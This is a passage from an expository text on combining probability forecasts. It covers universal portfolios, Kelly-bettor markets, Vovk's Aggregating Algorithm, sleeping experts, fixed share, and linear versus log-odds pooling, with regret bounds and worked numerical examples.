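These are worst cases. Cover shows that with two assets and an even spread, the universal fund typically ends with about √(2π/(nJ)) times the best blend's capital, if the best blend isn't too lopsided. For forecasts, J measures how much Ann and Ben disagree. To compute it, we divide the difference between the probabilities they gave to each day's outcome by the best blend's probability for that outcome, square the result, and average over the days. If Ann and Ben differ by ten points on forecasts near 50%, J is about 0.04. The regret after 1,000 days is then about 0.9, well below the guaranteed limit of 6.9, because the weights matter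 little when forecasters nearly agree.

With eight forecasters and only 100 days, however, even the better spread has a guarantee of 16.8, or 0.17 a day, which is probably more than blending would gain. Someone who can't decide can put half her money in a log fund and half in a universal fund. Her total loss will then be at most ln 2, or 0.69, above that of the better fund.

Cover's work concerned blends of stocks. According to Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Vovk and Watkins (1998), in *Universal Portfolio Selection*, instead considered experts who recommend portfolios and tried to match the best weighting of the experts. The regret of their method grows as the logarithm of the number of rounds, and Neyman and Roughgarden note that this result covers weighted averages of probabilities under log loss. Vovk and Watkins used the Aggregating Algorithm,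 Vovk's general method for combining strategies. It gives Cover's portfolio when the strategies are the full set of constant blends, although Cover found his independently.

Universal funds are slow to compute exactly. Li and Hoi say the time grows like nᵐ for m assets and n periods. For two forecasters, a grid of 101 blends is enough for most purposes, but for eight, even a grid in steps of 10% has 19,448. Faster methods adjust a single set of weights each day, but their guarantees are weaker. For one of them, *Soft-Bayes* (2019) proves a regret of at most 2√(nN ln N) + ln N against the best blend of N forecasters over n days, which is about 75 for two forecasters over 1,000 days.

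### Markets of Kelly bettors

A betting market can also act as a log fund, without anyone to run it. Suppose the traders in a market all follow Kelly's rule, so each of them in effect divides his whole wealth between rain and dry-day tickets in proportion to his probabilities. The traders' wealth adds up to 1, and nobody takes a fee. If the price of rain is P, the traders receive

(sum of wealth × forecast)/P

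rain tickets. When it rains, these tickets pay 1 each, and the payments have to equal the money in the market, which is 1. The price must therefore be the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their wealth. Rain multiplies a trader's wealth by p/P, as it did with Ann's share of the fund.

Beygelzimer and Langford conclude that the market price has a total log loss at most ln(1/s) higher than that of any trader who starts with a share s of the wealth. This follows because no trader can own more than all the money. If Ann starts with 1% of the wealth, the price's total log loss is at most about 4.6 higher than hers, however badly everyone else forecasts.

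They simulated 100 Kelly traders who started with equal wealth and had fixed forecasts drawn at random between 0 and 1. Over 150 rounds the price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely, although no trader changed their forecast. In one run, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and the richest traders by then were those with forecasts of about two thirds. The distribution of wealth matched the one that Bayes's rule gives for an unknown frequency. The price was close to 11/17, the share that Ville's coin-tossing player would put on heads after ten heads in 15 tosses.

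Many bettors stake only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and Langford show that this is the same as full Kelly betting with the probability λp + (1 − λ)P, where p is the bettor's own probability and P is the market price. Such a bettor has the same effect on the price as a full-Kelly bettor with λ times the wealth. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally rich, and Ann gives an event a probability of 90% while Ben gives it 50%. If both bet the full Kelly amount, the price is 70%. If Ben bets only a quarter of his, the price is 82%.

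When every trader uses the same λ, the price is still the wealth-weighted average, but each account is multiplied by 1 − λ + λp/P instead of p/P, so money moves between traders more slowly. In a simulation with λ = 0.2, the price kept fluctuating after the overall frequency had settled. It closely followed a frequency weighted toward recent rounds, in which an outcome counts half as much after 17 rounds.

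This slower movement weakens the bound on the market's regret. Because ln(1 − λ + λx) is never less than λ ln x, the regret against any one trader is at most (1/λ) ln(1/s), which is five times the earlier bound if λ = 0.2. In return, the market can do better than its best trader. When Ann and Ben take turns at being right and both use λ = 0.2, the market's total log loss after 20 days is 15.25, against 24.08 for full Kelly betting. Soft-Bayes updates its weights with the same formula as the traders' accounts, which is why it can compete with blends. Cautious traders, who may only want to limit their own risk, therefore make the market price behave more like a blend.

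These results assume that traders take the price as given and learn nothing from one another's bets, except to the extent that a λ below 1 accounts for such learning. If all traders were perfectly rational and knew it, the price would already reflect everything they knew, and they would have no reason to trade. A trader who doesn't know how much to trust his own forecast can treat it and the market price as two members of a fund. If he starts with half his money with each, he can't lose more than half of it by betting at the market's prices.

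### How the fund goes wrong

If Ann gives rain a probability of 0 and it rains, her account is emptied for good, even if she had been by far the best forecaster for years. The fund survives as long as another member still has money, but her forecasts no longer affect it. If every member gave probability 0 to what happened, the fund's loss is infinite and, as Vovk notes in his 1999 paper, no shares are left to update.

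One remedy is to open a second account for each forecaster and move every forecast in it 1% of the way towards 50%. This adds at most about 0.01 a day to the second account's log loss. If the forecaster gives 0% to an event that then happens, the second account's forecast is 0.5%, so it takes a log loss of 5.3 instead of losing all its money. Splitting each forecaster's starting share equally between the two accounts adds at most ln 2 to the fund's regret.

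Rounding on a computer can also empty an account. Standard floating-point arithmetic rounds e^(−746) to zero, and a forecaster who loses 0.6 a day reaches a total loss of 746 in about three and a half years. Storing the total losses and subtracting the smallest from all of them before taking exponentials avoids this and leaves the shares unchanged.

**Copies of one forecaster.** Suppose three friends of Ben's join the fund and repeat his forecasts. With equal starting shares, 80% of the money follows Ben's forecasts. If Ann says 90% and Ben says 50%, the fund's first forecast drops from 70% to 58%, and the limit on its regret against Ann rises from ln 2 (0.69) to ln 5 (1.61). The effect is limited and fades if Ann is better, but on a short record it can matter more than skill. Copies should divide one starting share among them.

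Near-copies are harder to deal with. The four AI models in the World Cup study agreed so closely that four equal shares would have been almost the same as one large share for their common opinion. We could give each family of similar forecasters one share and divide it within the family. In a market of Kelly traders, copies are a problem only if they bring new money, since a trader who splits his wealth among four accounts makes the same bets in total.

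The bound assumes that someone fixed the shares before the first outcome. If we look at the three-day record and then raise Ann's starting share to 90%, the fund's loss falls from 1.769 to 1.576, and if we give her everything, the regret disappears. But we chose these shares using outcomes that were unknown at the start. Choosing the members afterwards also makes the fund look better than it was. Someone who picks the five best of 100 forecasters and reports a fund of those five should quote the bound for 100 members, 4.61, not the 1.61 for five. She can use past records to set the shares, but the fund's own record then starts on the day she sets them.

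The mistake also occurs in spreadsheets when the formula for a day's forecast refers to the shares after that day's outcome. Each forecast then contains a little information about the outcome it is meant to predict. In the example, this would lower the fund's total loss from 1.769 to 1.588. On a long record with many members, the lower loss can look like forecasting skill.

A similar problem arises when outcomes arrive late. Someone who forecasts rain seven days ahead has to make several more forecasts before she learns the first outcome, so she cannot update the shares in time, and the bound of ln N no longer applies. She can instead run seven separate funds in rotation, so that she learns each fund's last outcome before she uses that fund again. The regret of each fund is at most ln N, so the total is at most 7 ln N.

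## Combining forecasts under other losses and in changing groups

The log fund weights its members by their capital, which is the exponential of a difference in log losses. A group that uses the Brier loss can use the same kind of weight, e^(−η × past loss), but the weighted average of the forecasts no longer has the best guarantee. Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm uses the weights to combine the forecasts in a different way, and it works for every mixable loss.

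### The Aggregating Algorithm

The user picks a rate η no larger than the loss's mixability constant, which is 2 for the Brier loss, and gives each forecaster a starting weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Chernov and colleagues set out the daily procedure. For forecasts of rain it comes to this:

1. Multiply each member's starting weight by e^(−η × his total loss so far), and divide the results by their sum.
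2. For each outcome, compute the exponential average of the members' losses, −(1/η) ln(sum of weight × e^(−η × loss)). This gives a rain number and a dry number.
3. Announce a forecast whose loss will be no more than the rain number if it rains, and no more than the dry number if it doesn't.
4. After the outcome, add the day's losses to the totals.

Under log loss with η = 1, only the weighted average satisfies step 3, so the algorithm is the log fund.

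Researchers call the rule for step 3 a substitution function. As the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) points out, the rule has to produce a forecast before anyone knows the outcome, so a single forecast must satisfy both numbers. For the Brier loss a simple rule works:

forecast = 1/2 + (dry number − rain number)/2.

A forecast of p has a loss of p² on a dry day and (1 − p)² on a rainy one, so the dry-day loss minus the rainy-day loss is 2p − 1. The rule picks the p that makes this equal to the dry-day number minus the rainy-day number, so the loss is below the corresponding number by the same amount in either case. *Prediction of Locally Stationary Data Using Expert Advice* (2023) gives a version of the rule for any quantity with known lower and upper limits.

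The mixability check used Ann's 90% and Ben's 50% with equal weights and η = 2. The combined forecast could lose at most 0.116 if it rained and 0.455 if it didn't, and their average, 70%, was too high to meet both limits. The rule gives 67.0%, which loses 0.109 if it rains and 0.449 if it doesn't, about 0.007 below each limit.

Here is the algorithm on the three days that illustrated the log fund, with Ben always saying 50%.

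| Day | Ann's forecast | Ann's weight | Rain number | Dry number | Combined forecast | Outcome | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 50.0% | 0.116 | 0.455 | 0.670 | rain | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 61.8% | 0.110 | 0.454 | 0.672 | rain | 0.108 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 71.1% | 0.131 | 0.408 | 0.638 | dry | 0.408 |

The combination loses 0.624 in total, compared with 0.540 for Ann and 0.750 for Ben.

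### Why the regret is at most (ln N)/η

Let W be the sum, over all members, of starting weight × e^(−η × total loss so far). Before the first day W is 1. The weights in step 1 are the terms of this sum divided by W, so the exponential average for the outcome that actually occurs is

−(1/η) ln(W after the day / W before the day).

When we add these averages over all the days, each intermediate W appears once on top and once below and cancels. The total is −(1/η) ln W, with W taken at the end. By step 3, the combination never loses more than the day's average, so its total loss L is at most −(1/η) ln W. Finally, W is at least as large as any one of its terms. For a member with starting weight s and total loss ℓ, this gives

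L ≤ ℓ + (1/η) ln(1/s).

With N equal weights, the regret is at most (ln N)/η. *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence* (2021) gives this short proof. Step 3 uses mixability to guarantee that a suitable forecast exists. The other steps hold for any loss.

In the example, W ends at 0.281, and −½ ln 0.281 is 0.634, which is also the sum of the numbers for the outcomes that occurred, 0.116, 0.110 and 0.408. The actual loss is slightly lower, at 0.624. Relative to Ann, it was guaranteed to be at most 0.540 + 0.347 = 0.887.

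No method can guarantee a regret below (ln N)/η for N forecasters when η is the mixability constant. Vovk and Zhdanov print a proof by Chris Watkins. Suppose a method kept the regret for N forecasters below some smaller number a. Given N² forecasters, we could split them into N groups of N, combine each group, and then combine the N results, for a regret of at most 2a. With N³ forecasters the regret would be at most 3a. The same proportional saving would remain as the number of forecasters grew in this way, but Vovk had already shown that no such saving is possible when there are enough forecasters.

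### Averaging the forecasts instead

Someone could keep the algorithm's weights but announce the weighted average of the forecasts. The proof still works if the average always satisfies step 3. For the Brier loss, this requires a rate of at most 1/2, according to *Online Learning with Continuous Ranked Probability Score* (2019). At a rate of 1/2, Ann and Ben's numbers on the first day rise to 0.126 and 0.510, and the 70% forecast meets both. But the guarantee weakens from (ln N)/2 to 2 ln N, or from 1.04 to 4.16 with eight forecasters.

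The algorithm's forecast and the weighted average differ much less than their guarantees. If m is the weighted average of the forecasts and V is their weighted variance, the algorithm with η = 2 moves the average toward 50% by roughly 2V(2m − 1). Ann and Ben's forecasts on the first day have V = 0.04, and the shift is three percentage points. If they had said 75% and 65%, it would have been 0.2 points. The average can also have a smaller loss than the algorithm. With the weights in the table, the averages would have lost 0.601 over the three days, compared with the algorithm's 0.624, because they were farther from 50% and it rained twice.

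We can also use the substitution rule to combine forecasts of a quantity such as temperature. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier losses for the events "the temperature is below x", so we can apply the rule separately at every x. The combined probabilities still rise with x, because the rule's result goes up whenever a member's probability does. If the temperature always stays within a range of 50 degrees, the total regret against the better of two forecasters is at most 25 ln 2, or about 17 degrees, no matter how many forecasts are scored. *AdaWeather* (2026) uses the same rule, with a continuous spread of members, to mix probabilistic weather forecasts.

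### Losses that are not mixable

Under the absolute loss, no forecast may satisfy step 3. The algorithm can then settle for a forecast that loses at most c times the exponential average, where c is a little more than 1. The proof goes through with the extra factor and gives

L ≤ cℓ + (c/η) ln N.

Chernov and colleagues state that c can be as low as η/(2 ln(2/(1 + e^(−η)))), which is 1.026 when η is 0.1. If eight people forecast 1,000 events and the best of them loses 300, the combination loses at most about 329. Of the extra 29, about 8 comes from the factor c and 21 from the second term. A smaller η would reduce the first part and increase the second. With the best choice of η, the regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds.

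*Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions* (Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, 1998) shows that this is not a weakness of the algorithm. For a large class of losses, the smallest regret anyone can guarantee is either proportional to ln N or at least of order √(T ln N), where T is the number of rounds. Log loss and Brier loss belong to the first group and absolute loss to the second. Some contrived losses fit in neither.

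The earlier example of a fair coin, with one forecaster who always says 0 and another who always says 1, shows where the square root comes from. Under the absolute loss, every forecast loses 1/2 a toss on average, but after T tosses the luckier of the two forecasters has lost about 0.4√T less than T/2. The gap is about 40 after 10,000 tosses, and nobody could have known in advance which forecaster would be luckier. Under the Brier loss, the regret against the better of two forecasters never exceeds 0.35.

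The same division appears when the members are learning methods instead of people. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) combines K Bayesian methods that differ in choices a statistician would normally have to fix in advance, such as the learning rate. Each method has a probability distribution over possible parameter values. Combining the methods adds about √(T ln K) to the loss if we score each method by the average loss of its parameter values, but only about ln K if we use the exponential average, even for losses that are not mixable.

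The smaller extra loss isn't a pure improvement, because the exponential average can be lower than the average loss. A method that puts half its probability on a forecast of 0 and half on a forecast of 1 has an average absolute loss of 0.5 whatever happens, but with η = 1 its exponential average is 0.380. Jun and Ohn therefore choose the score to suit the purpose. For prediction intervals, where the average loss matters, they accept the larger square-root extra loss. For forecasts of a whole probability distribution under log loss, the exponential average is itself the log loss of the method's prediction, so the smaller extra loss applies to that prediction. They use this to fit a curve of unknown smoothness by running about log₂ T versions with different settings. With a million observations, there are 20 versions and the total extra loss is about 3.

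### A test on bookmakers' odds

Vovk and Zhdanov tested the Aggregating Algorithm with bookmakers as the forecasters. Their football data covers 8,999 matches in English leagues from the 2005/2006 season to the 2008/2009 season, with odds from eight bookmakers. Their tennis data covers 10,087 matches from 2004 to 2007, with odds from four bookmakers. They used Brier's original score, which adds up the squared errors over all outcomes, so the largest possible loss on a match is 2 and the correct rate is η = 1.

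Vovk and Zhdanov first had to turn the odds into probabilities. Suppose a bookmaker pays 1.25 per unit staked on one tennis player and 4.00 on the other. The inverses, 0.80 and 0.25, add up to 1.05. Dividing both by 1.05 gives 76.2% and 23.8%. Vovk and Zhdanov preferred a formula by Victor Khutsishvili, which raises both inverses to the same power, chosen so that the results add up to 1. Here the power is 1.10 and the probabilities are 78.2% and 21.8%. The formula gives outsiders lower probabilities than division does, which allows for people's tendency to bet too much on them.

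Khutsishvili uses double bets to argue that a probability is a power of the odds. When a bookmaker considers two events independent, his odds for both together are the product of the separate odds, and the probability of both is the product of the separate probabilities. Only a power function from odds to probabilities is consistent with both rules.

His formula lowered every bookmaker's total loss, by between 0.7 and 5.8 in football and between 1.3 and 11.6 in tennis. The choice of formula mattered about as much as the choice of bookmaker, since the totals ranged only from 5,585.7 to 5,596.6 in football and from 3,935.3 to 3,953.8 in tennis.

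The next table shows the largest amount by which each method's total loss ever exceeded that of the best bookmaker at the time. The weighted averages use the same kind of weights as the algorithm. Their lower rates, 3/16 and 1/4, give the best guarantee for averaging.

| Data | Method | Largest regret | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | Aggregating Algorithm | 1.23 | 2.08 |
| Football | Weighted average, η = 3/16 | 1.41 | 11.09 |
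| Football | Weighted average, η = 1 | 1.23 | none |
| Tennis | Aggregating Algorithm | 1.11 | 1.39 |
| Tennis | Weighted average, η = 1/4 | 2.06 | 5.55 |
| Tennis | Weighted average, η = 1 | 1.12 | none |

Over about 10,000 matches, the algorithm's total loss never exceeded the best bookmaker's by as much as one badly wrong forecast can add. In tennis, the gap came close to the guaranteed limit. Weighted averaging at the same rate did equally well on both data sets, although nobody had proved that it would. This fits the rule for the shift toward 50%, since bookmakers rarely disagree by much. For the same reason, the test provides little evidence about groups whose members hold very different opinions.

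Vovk and Zhdanov also tried cruder methods: averaging with equal weights, copying whichever bookmaker had the lowest loss so far, and using the log fund's weights. Each failed badly on some natural part of the data, though none did badly throughout. Copying the leader violated the algorithm's bound only slightly in football but by a wide margin in tennis. The results changed very little when the weights stayed fixed during matches played at the same time, as they would have to in real use.

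### Members who abstain

Few groups have a forecast from every member on every question. A 1997 paper by Yoav Freund and colleagues introduced a way to handle the gaps by counting an absent member as agreeing with the combined forecast. *Sleeping Experts*, a set of lecture slides from Royal Holloway, sums this up as "let a sleeping expert follow awake ones".

This seems circular, because the combination would then depend on itself. Let x be the combination's loss, a the total weight of the members who are present, and A the sum of weight × e^(−η × loss) over those members. Step 3 requires

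e^(−ηx) ≥ A + (1 − a)e^(−ηx).

Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves ae^(−ηx) ≥ A, which does not involve the absent members. So we can rescale the weights of the members present to add up to 1 and run the algorithm on them alone.

After the outcome, Chernov and Vovk leave the absent members' weights unchanged and multiply each other member's weight by

e^(η × (combination's loss − member's loss)).

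Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara start with a third of the weight each, and Cara skips the first day. Under log loss, Ann's 90% and Ben's 50% forecasts of rain combine to 70%. If it rains, Ann's weight rises to 0.429, Ben's falls to 0.238 and Cara's stays at 0.333. It would be a mistake to multiply the weights of those present by e^(−η × loss) and leave Cara's alone, because Ann's weight would then fall to 0.300 although she made the best forecast, and members could gain influence by staying away.

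Over the days when a member took part, the combination's total loss is at most that member's total plus (ln N)/η. Choosing only easy questions doesn't give a member an unfair advantage, because the combination is compared with him on the same questions. The guarantee is weak for members who forecast rarely. In a group of 100 scored by log loss, if a member made only five forecasts, the combination's total loss on those five may be up to 4.6 higher than his.

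A member can also abstain in part. If he is 30% confident in his own forecast, the algorithm can treat 30% of his weight as following that forecast and 70% as following the combination. The bound then multiplies each day's difference between the combination's loss and his own by his confidence that day.

### When the best member changes

The guarantees so far compare the combination with one member over the whole record. If the best member changes, the weights can take a long time to adjust. Suppose Ann gives 90% probability to the actual outcome for 100 days and 10% for the next 100, and Ben does the reverse. By day 100, Ann's account in a log fund is 9¹⁰⁰ times as large as Ben's, and Ben needs the whole second period to catch up. The fund's total log loss is 240.8, the same as Ann's and Ben's individual losses.

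Fixed share, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1998, solves this problem by taking a small share σ of the total weight every day and dividing it equally among the members. With σ = 1%, Ben still has about 0.6% of the weight on day 100. His weight grows to 5% after one good day, 34% after two and 82% after three. The total loss over the 200 days is 27.8, compared with 21.1 for someone who knew when to switch from Ann to Ben.

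We can find the cost by thinking of the combination as a collection of bettors with lists, as with the universal fund. Each list names one member for every day. A list starts with a share of 1/N, keeps at least 1 − σ of it on each day when it names the same member as the day before, and keeps σ/N of it when it changes. The regret against a list with m changes over T days is therefore at most

(1/η)(ln N + m ln(N/σ) + (T − 1 − m) ln(1/(1 − σ))).

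In the example this bound is 8.0, and the actual regret was 6.8. The best σ is about m/T, and the bound then grows roughly as m ln(NT). If the best member never changes, a share of 1% can increase the log loss by as much as 0.01 a day, or about 37 over ten years. Someone who doesn't know how often changes will occur can run several values of σ and combine the results with the algorithm. This adds the logarithm of the number of values, divided by η, to the bound. Sharing also lets a member regain weight after a forecast of 0% has reduced it to zero.

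With fixed share, each change of leader adds at least (ln N)/η to the loss bound, even when the new leader has led before. This is more than necessary when a few good members of a large group take turns leading. In 2001, Olivier Bousquet and Manfred Warmuth proposed mixing in the weights from earlier days, so that a member who once had a high weight recovers quickly. The bound then includes ln N once for each good member instead of once for each change. Each return to an earlier leader still adds an amount that depends on how the method weights the earlier days.

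Some members also learn from the outcomes, so their forecasts depend on which outcomes they see. A forecaster who follows Laplace's rule of succession gives rain a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days in n. After ten rainy days and then ten dry ones, he says 50% when the rain returns. If he had learned only from the rainy days, he would say 92%. *Freezing and Sleeping* (Koolen and van Erven, 2010) combines forecasters who learn only from the periods in which they are used, which requires knowing how they learn. The paper distinguishes two cases with the example of someone who predicts the pictures of a television show. During a commercial break the show stops, so she should continue from where it left off. If the viewer switches to another channel, the show continues, so she should allow for the time she missed. The paper's bounds cover any mixable loss.

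Often the right forecast drifts instead of jumping from one member to another. Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama (2025), in *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses*, treat every possible parameter value as a member. They start with weights in the shape of a bell curve and return a share of 1/T to that curve each day. If the target moves by a total distance of P over T days, the regret grows as

T^(1/3) × P^(2/3) × ln T.

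We can see roughly why for a single probability. If it drifts by a total of 1 over 1,000 days, we can split the period into ten blocks of 100 days. Within a block the probability moves by 0.1, so a constant forecast adds at most about 0.01 a day to the Brier loss, or 1 per block. Finding a good constant adds a multiple of ln T to the loss in each block. Fewer blocks would increase the total loss from drift, and more blocks would increase the total loss from finding the constants.

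The method does not need to know P in advance. In problems with d parameters, its regret bound is proportional to d, while the best earlier bound grew as d^(10/3), which is more than 2,000 for ten parameters. The new bound's power of T is the best possible for squared errors. But an older bound that needs only convexity grows as √(T(1 + P)). If we ignore the unknown constants, the convexity bound is 45 in the example and the new bound is about 76. They become equal at about a million days, so the improvement may not show in a forecasting record of ordinary length.

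### Members who judge by different losses

Chernov and Vovk show that a single combined forecast can satisfy members who care about different losses, such as log loss for Ann and Brier loss for Ben. For each member, the combination's regret, measured by that member's own loss, is at most (ln N)/η, where η is the mixability constant of that loss. This requires every loss to be both proper and mixable.

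They obtain this from defensive forecasting, which reaches the same bounds as the Aggregating Algorithm when everyone uses one loss. Each member has an account holding

e^(η × (combination's total loss − member's total loss)),

with both totals in his own loss and η its constant. As in the proof of Vovk's theorem, a proper mixable loss makes each account's daily change a bet that is fair or unfavourable at the combination's odds. Because every loss is proper, the accounts all bet at the same odds, and their average does too. Some forecast therefore exists at which the average cannot rise, whether or not it rains. The average starts at 1, so no account can ever exceed N, and this is the bound.

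If Ann forecasts 90% and is scored by log loss, and Ben forecasts 50% and is scored by the Brier loss, the method gives a forecast of 70.7%. Their accounts, each starting at 1, then total 1.99 after either outcome. If both were scored by log loss, the forecast would be 70.0%, and if both were scored by the Brier loss, 67.0%.

We can also limit the regret to every member under both losses at once by entering each member twice, once with each loss. With eight forecasters, the regret is then at most ln 16 = 2.77 under log loss and 1.39 under the Brier loss, compared with 2.08 and 1.04 when only one loss is used. So a group that can't agree on which loss is better can still agree on a combined forecast, with only a small increase in the regret bounds.

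Defensive forecasting also works when members react to the combined forecast, for example by always forecasting five points higher. Chernov and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds as long as each member's forecast changes continuously with the combined one. The Aggregating Algorithm needs an extra step in this case to find a combined forecast that is consistent with the reactions it causes.

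Entering each member once per loss doesn't work if the list of losses is infinite. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, construct one forecaster whose regret against N members is about

T^(1/3) × (ln N)^(2/3) / η

for every mixable proper loss at once, apart from factors of ln T. No method can do essentially better, even with two members. To prove this, they divide the record into phases with different true probabilities. One member always says slightly more than the truth and the other slightly less, and in each phase luck favours one of them. After the outcomes, an opponent picks a loss that puts extra weight on the phases where luck favoured a particular member. The forecaster cannot prepare for this, because the choice comes after his last forecast. Each phase needs its own stretch of the probability scale, so there is room for only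 about T^(1/3) of them.

If we also allow proper losses that are not mixable, the guarantee no longer holds. Liu and colleagues give two members for whom any forecaster has an expected regret of at least T/12 under some proper loss with values between 0 and 1. This happens with losses that jump at a threshold, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1. One example is the loss that only counts how often a forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. People who act only when a probability passes some level have losses of this kind. A forecaster who knows a finite list of such levels in advance can keep the regret to about the square root of T.

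The final method combines these guarantees. Its regret stays bounded under log loss and Brier loss, grows as T^(1/3) for all other mixable proper losses, and grows as √T for the count of forecasts on the wrong side of 50%.

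## Choosing between averaging probabilities and averaging log odds

The log fund's forecast is a weighted average of its members' probabilities, but much of the work on log loss recommends averaging their log odds. The two recommendations are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Averaging log odds is sure to beat the forecasters' average log loss on every question, by an amount that can be calculated in advance, while a fund is sure to do nearly as well as the best forecaster over many questions.

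Suppose Ann gives an event a probability of 50% and Ben gives it 10%, and we trust them equally. Their *linear pool* is the average of the probabilities, 30%. Their *log pool* is the probability we get by averaging the log odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the product of the odds. Ann's odds are 1 to 1 and Ben's are 1 to 9, so the pooled odds are 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%.

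### What each kind of average guarantees

If we tossed a coin to decide whether to copy Ann's or Ben's forecast, our expected log loss would be the average of their log losses. Both pools have a lower log loss than this average, whatever the outcome.

| Forecast | Log loss if the event happens | Gain over the average | Log loss if it fails | Gain over the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Ann's and Ben's losses | 1.498 | | 0.399 | |
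| Linear pool, 30% | 1.204 | 0.294 | 0.357 | 0.043 |
| Log pool, 25% | 1.386 | 0.112 | 0.288 | 0.112 |

To see why the log pool gains the same amount either way, we can compute it directly from the probabilities. The geometric mean of Ann's 0.5 and Ben's 0.1 is 0.224. For the event failing, the geometric mean of 0.5 and 0.9 is 0.671. These add up to only 0.894, so we divide both by this normalising factor, H, to get 25% and 75%. If the event happens, the pool's log loss is

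−ln(0.224/H) = −ln 0.224 + ln H.

The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so −ln 0.224 is exactly the average of Ann's and Ben's losses. The pool's loss is therefore lower by ln(1/H), which is 0.112. The same steps work if the event fails, with the same H. (This is also the H of Jeffreys's law. When Skeptic profits from a lasting disagreement between two forecasters, he does it by betting on their log pool.)

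A forecast of 25% guarantees a gain of 0.112, and no other forecast guarantees as much, because a higher one gains less if the event fails and a lower one gains less if it happens.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) prove a general version in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*. Each proper loss has its own pool, which maximizes the guaranteed gain over a forecaster picked at random according to the weights. This gain is the same for every outcome. For a yes-or-no question, we can find the pool from the partial losses, λ₀(p) if the event fails and λ₁(p) if it happens. The two gains are equal only if the pool's λ₀ − λ₁ is the weighted average of the forecasters' λ₀ − λ₁. This difference increases with p, so only one forecast satisfies the condition. For log loss, the difference is the log odds. For the Brier loss, it is 2p − 1, so averaging it is the same as averaging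 the probabilities.

| Loss function | What to average | Pool of 50% and 10% | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 25.0% | 0.112 |
| Brier loss | p | 30.0% | 0.040 |
| Spherical loss | (2p − 1)/√(p² + (1 − p)²) | 33.6% | 0.042 |

The guaranteed gain is never negative. Because it is the same for both outcomes, it equals its expected value under the pooled forecast. That expected value can't be negative because the loss is proper, so anyone who believed the pooled forecast would expect it to have the lowest loss. Neyman and Roughgarden also describe the guarantee as a contract. Someone whose pay depends on her log score hires Ann and Ben and promises each of them half of what their own forecast would have earned. If she announces the log pool, she keeps a profit of 0.112 under either outcome.

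The average forecaster is easy to beat if one of the forecasters is poor. The fund's regret bound is relative to the best forecaster instead, and is ln 2 for two members. Suppose Ann and Ben repeat their forecasts for 100 days. The table gives total log losses for three frequencies of the event.

| Days on which the event happens | Ann, 50% | Ben, 10% | Their average | Log pool, 25% | Linear pool, 30% | Log fund |
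|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69.3 | 120.4 | 94.9 | 83.7 | 78.0 | 70.0 |
| 25 | 69.3 | 65.5 | 67.4 | 56.2 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| 10 | 69.3 | 32.5 | 50.9 | 39.8 | 44.1 | 33.2 |

The log pool's loss is 11.2 lower than the average's in every row. When Ann or Ben is right, the fund loses only 0.7 more than that person, and both equal-weight pools do much worse. When the event happens on 25 days, neither forecaster is right. Nearly all of the fund's money ends up with Ben, and both pools easily beat the fund.

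The two pools, like other blends, can join the fund as members. If the members are Ann, Ben and both pools, the fund's total log loss is at most ln 4, or about 1.39, above the lowest total among the four.

### The case for averaging log odds

Differences between small probabilities have little effect on a linear pool, even when they matter for decisions. Neyman and Roughgarden give the example of hurricane forecasts, where a 0.1% chance may not be worth preparing for but a 1% chance may call for significant preparations. If a well-informed model gives 0.1% and a poorly informed one gives 20%, the linear pool is about 10% and the log pool is 1.6%. A calibrated forecaster, whose events happen as often as he predicts, needs strong evidence to say 0.1%, whereas a forecast of 20% may only reflect a lack of evidence. But a consultant looking for the closest races in an election hardly cares whether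 an outsider's chance is 0.1% or 1%, so the Brier loss and the linear pool may suit her better.

The main theoretical argument for averaging log odds is *external Bayesianity*, which Christian Genest analysed in 1984. A pooling method has this property if updating each forecast on shared evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Suppose new evidence is twice as likely to appear if the event will happen than if it won't, so it doubles everyone's odds. Ann moves from 50% to 67% and Ben from 10% to 18%. Averaging their log odds gives 25% before the evidence and 40% after, and doubling the odds of 25% also gives 40%. Averaging their probabilities gives 30% before and 42% after, but doubling the odds of 30% gives 46%.

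The fund avoids this inconsistency because its weights change. Suppose the evidence had an 80% chance of appearing if the event was going to happen and a 40% chance otherwise. Ann's forecast then implied a 60% chance of seeing the evidence and Ben's a 44% chance, so Ann's share of the money rises from 50% to 58% when it appears. Weighting the updated forecasts by these shares gives 46%, the same result as updating the original average directly. External Bayesianity is therefore an objection to linear pools with fixed weights, but not to the fund.

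Extreme forecasts may also come from people who know more. A reply to the online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulates a probability that drifts as news arrives, with each forecaster reporting its value at a random moment. Every forecaster is calibrated, but those who looked later know more, and their forecasts tend to be more extreme. Averaging log odds gives these forecasters more influence than averaging probabilities does, and it did better over a wide range of settings.

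### The case for averaging probabilities

The essay's main objection to averaging log odds is that the resulting probabilities may not sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the log odds gives each outcome a probability of about 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%. Averaging the probabilities gives each outcome exactly one third.

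We can fix this by taking the geometric mean for each outcome and dividing each mean by their sum, but the probability of A then depends on how we group the alternatives. Suppose Ann gives a governor a 50% chance of winning re-election against two challengers, and Ben gives the governor 10%.

| Candidate | Ann | Ben | Linear pool | Log pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 50% | 10% | 30% | 58% |
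| First challenger | 49% | 1% | 25% | 18% |
| Second challenger | 1% | 89% | 45% | 24% |

The log pool was 25% when we asked only whether the governor would win. With three candidates it was 58%, higher than either forecast. The linear pool was 30% in both cases.

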